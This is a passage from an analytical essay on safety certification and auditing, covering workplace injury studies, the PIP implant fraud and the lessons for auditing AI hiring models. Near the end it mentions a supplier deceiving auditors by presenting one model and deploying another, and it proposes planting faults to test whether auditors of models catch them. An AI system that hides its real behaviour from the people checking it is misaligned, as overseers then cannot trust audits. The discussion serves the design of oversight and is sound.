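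*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) compares injuries at certified and uncertified US workplaces between 1995 and 2016. LRQA's *ISO 45001* (2022), an interview with the chair of the standard's ISO committee, describes the data behind an earlier version of the study. Ten certifiers supplied the names, addresses and certification dates of just over 1,300 workplaces. The injury figures came from a government survey of about 230,000 workplaces a year, which private employers must answer by law.

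A certified workplace may have fewer injuries because safer workplaces seek certification, because certification makes them safer, or both. The researchers separated these two effects by looking at different periods:

1. To measure selection, they compared workplaces before any of them had a certificate. In the earlier version, each additional injury or illness was associated with 21% lower odds of obtaining certification within the next two years.
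2. To measure improvement, they matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had seemed about equally likely to seek certification. They then compared how injuries changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences.

Suppose injuries fall from 10 a year to 6 at certified workplaces, and from 10 to 7.5 at matched uncertified ones. The matched workplaces suggest that injuries at the certified ones would have fallen to 7.5 without certification, so the estimated effect is 1.5 fewer injuries a year, a 20% reduction from 7.5. A before-and-after comparison of the certified workplaces alone would put the reduction at 40%.

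The study estimated that injuries and illnesses fell by 20% after certification, and that cases leading to a job transfer or restricted work fell by 24%. Certified workplaces were therefore safer on average, both because safer workplaces sought certification and because they improved further afterwards.

Matching can only account for differences that appear in the data. If a new manager seeks certification and also replaces dangerous machinery, the estimated effect of certification will include the effect of replacing the machinery. The Gujarat trial avoided this problem by assigning plants at random.

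Certifiers have described the results more confidently than the study design supports. BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* says the research managed to "conclusively prove" that such a standard benefits an organisation's growth and development. The study measured injuries, and BSI itself says the comparison included only about 300 certified workplaces.

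### Why the result may not carry over to AI certificates

Macpherson and colleagues matched 346 Ontario firms that obtained a safety certificate with 310 that did not. The rate of injuries that caused lost working time fell 28% further in the certified firms (95% interval 16% to 37%). But there was no such difference for less serious injuries, and the certificate had no effect in small firms or outside construction.

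*Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* found nearly the opposite pattern across industries. Lost-time injuries fell by 17% in manufacturing, while the estimate for construction was compatible with anything from a 22% fall to a 20% rise. The average effect of one scheme is therefore a poor guide to the effect of another, even when both concern workplace injuries.

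Selection can also work in the opposite direction. According to LRQA, two smaller studies in Spain found that organisations that sought safety certification had higher incident rates at the time than those that did not. The organisations seeking certification may have wanted help with a problem they already knew about.

Either pattern could occur among suppliers of hiring models. Careful suppliers may find ISO/IEC 42001 easier to meet, while suppliers with a poor reputation may have more to gain from a certificate. If large employers begin to demand certification, nearly every supplier will seek it, and a certificate will become less useful for telling suppliers apart.

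To find out which pattern applies, researchers would need comparable results from certified and uncertified suppliers over several years. A regulator could collect selection rates, but not the number of wrongly rejected applicants.

### Corrective actions that miss the hazard

An auditor can report a real problem and still recommend a correction that does little to fix it. If forklifts share a walkway with pedestrians, the company may be able to close the finding either by installing a barrier or by merely updating its traffic plan.

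Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae examined 327 corrective actions from safety audits. According to TapRooT's *Do your audits identify critical safety issues?*, only about 16% were strongly connected to the hazard in the audit question. TapRooT sells a method for investigating incidents, so it benefits when companies doubt their audits.

A corrective action can be useful even if it is only weakly connected to safety. For example, a company may have to update its traffic plan before it can decide where to put a barrier. But if most corrections are of this kind, the number of corrected findings is a poor measure of how much safer a workplace has become. The ICO's count of accepted recommendations from its audits of hiring tools has the same weakness, because it does not show how many of them changed the treatment of applicants.

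Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) analysed 44 reports on major accidents for claims about what a better audit could have done, and identified nine kinds of audit failure. The claims are judgements that investigators made after they knew which hazard mattered. The sample also leaves out audits of sites where no accident followed, so the study cannot show how often auditors miss a serious hazard.

Injuries nevertheless fell after certification, possibly because companies improve safety mainly while preparing for it, when they have to identify hazards and make people responsible for them. Much of the benefit might also come from the minority of corrections that do address hazards. LRQA's interviewee acknowledges that the injury study does not show what certified workplaces did differently.

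In the hiring example, an auditor who learns that the employer rejects 55% of qualified applicants in group B could ask for a revised fairness policy. But to address the harm, the employer would have to change the model, the threshold or the way recruiters use the scores, then test whether the error rate had fallen.

### A certified quality system and a dangerous product

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants containing industrial silicone instead of the approved medical silicone. About 300,000 women received them, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017). French courts later convicted PIP's founder and several executives and managers of fraud, as National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports.

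PIP had chosen the German company TÜV Rheinland as the notified body to assess its quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined. The French authorities discovered the industrial silicone in 2010.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received the implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) gave these answers:

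- A notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records.
- If it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties.
- Its work was meant to protect patients, but national law determined when it was liable to them.

The Court did not decide whether TÜV Rheinland had neglected its duties in this case.

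Under this rule, a notified body has to look further only once it has evidence of a problem, but it is less likely to find any if it announces its visits and does not examine records or products. A manufacturer that intends to deceive an auditor can prepare for an announced visit.

EU law later added checks of the product to the audit of a medical-device manufacturer's quality system. The Medical Device Regulation, adopted in April 2017 and applied since May 2021, requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers of higher-risk devices at least once every five years. During these visits they must test samples of the devices or of the production process.

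PIP is a single case of deliberate fraud, so it cannot show how often quality-system audits miss dangerous products. A software supplier could deceive an auditor in the same way, by presenting one model and giving employers another. An unannounced comparison of the audited model with the version in use would be the equivalent of testing an implant from the production line. However, no notified body would make this check on a hiring system, because providers assess their own systems.

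### Checking auditors without ground truth

An auditor of a hiring system can check only part of the work against evidence as firm as that available in other industries. In Gujarat, a college could measure the pollution in the same chimney the auditor had tested and treat its own reading as correct. Chemists can identify silicone, and employers can usually count injuries, though some go unreported.

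A second auditor can recalculate selection rates from the decision log, confirm the model version and repeat paired tests. These checks can be more exact than the backchecks in Gujarat, where pollution varied from day to day, because they can rerun the same version on the same applications. But the second auditor has no better way than the first to find out which rejected applicants would have done the job well.

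Suppose two auditors are paid a bonus for accuracy, judged by how closely their estimates agree. Both estimate a hiring system's error rate by asking recruiters to reread rejected applications. If the recruiters all undervalue foreign degrees, the auditors may agree closely and both earn the bonus with wrong estimates. Disagreement would still show that at least one estimate is wrong.

A regulator could create ground truth for some tests by planting faults, as researchers have done with language models. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. They considered backchecks a good substitute in their trial, but Rahman's idea is easier to apply to a hiring model. The regulator could give an auditor a copy of the model that deducts ten points for a foreign degree and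 see whether the auditor reports the deduction.
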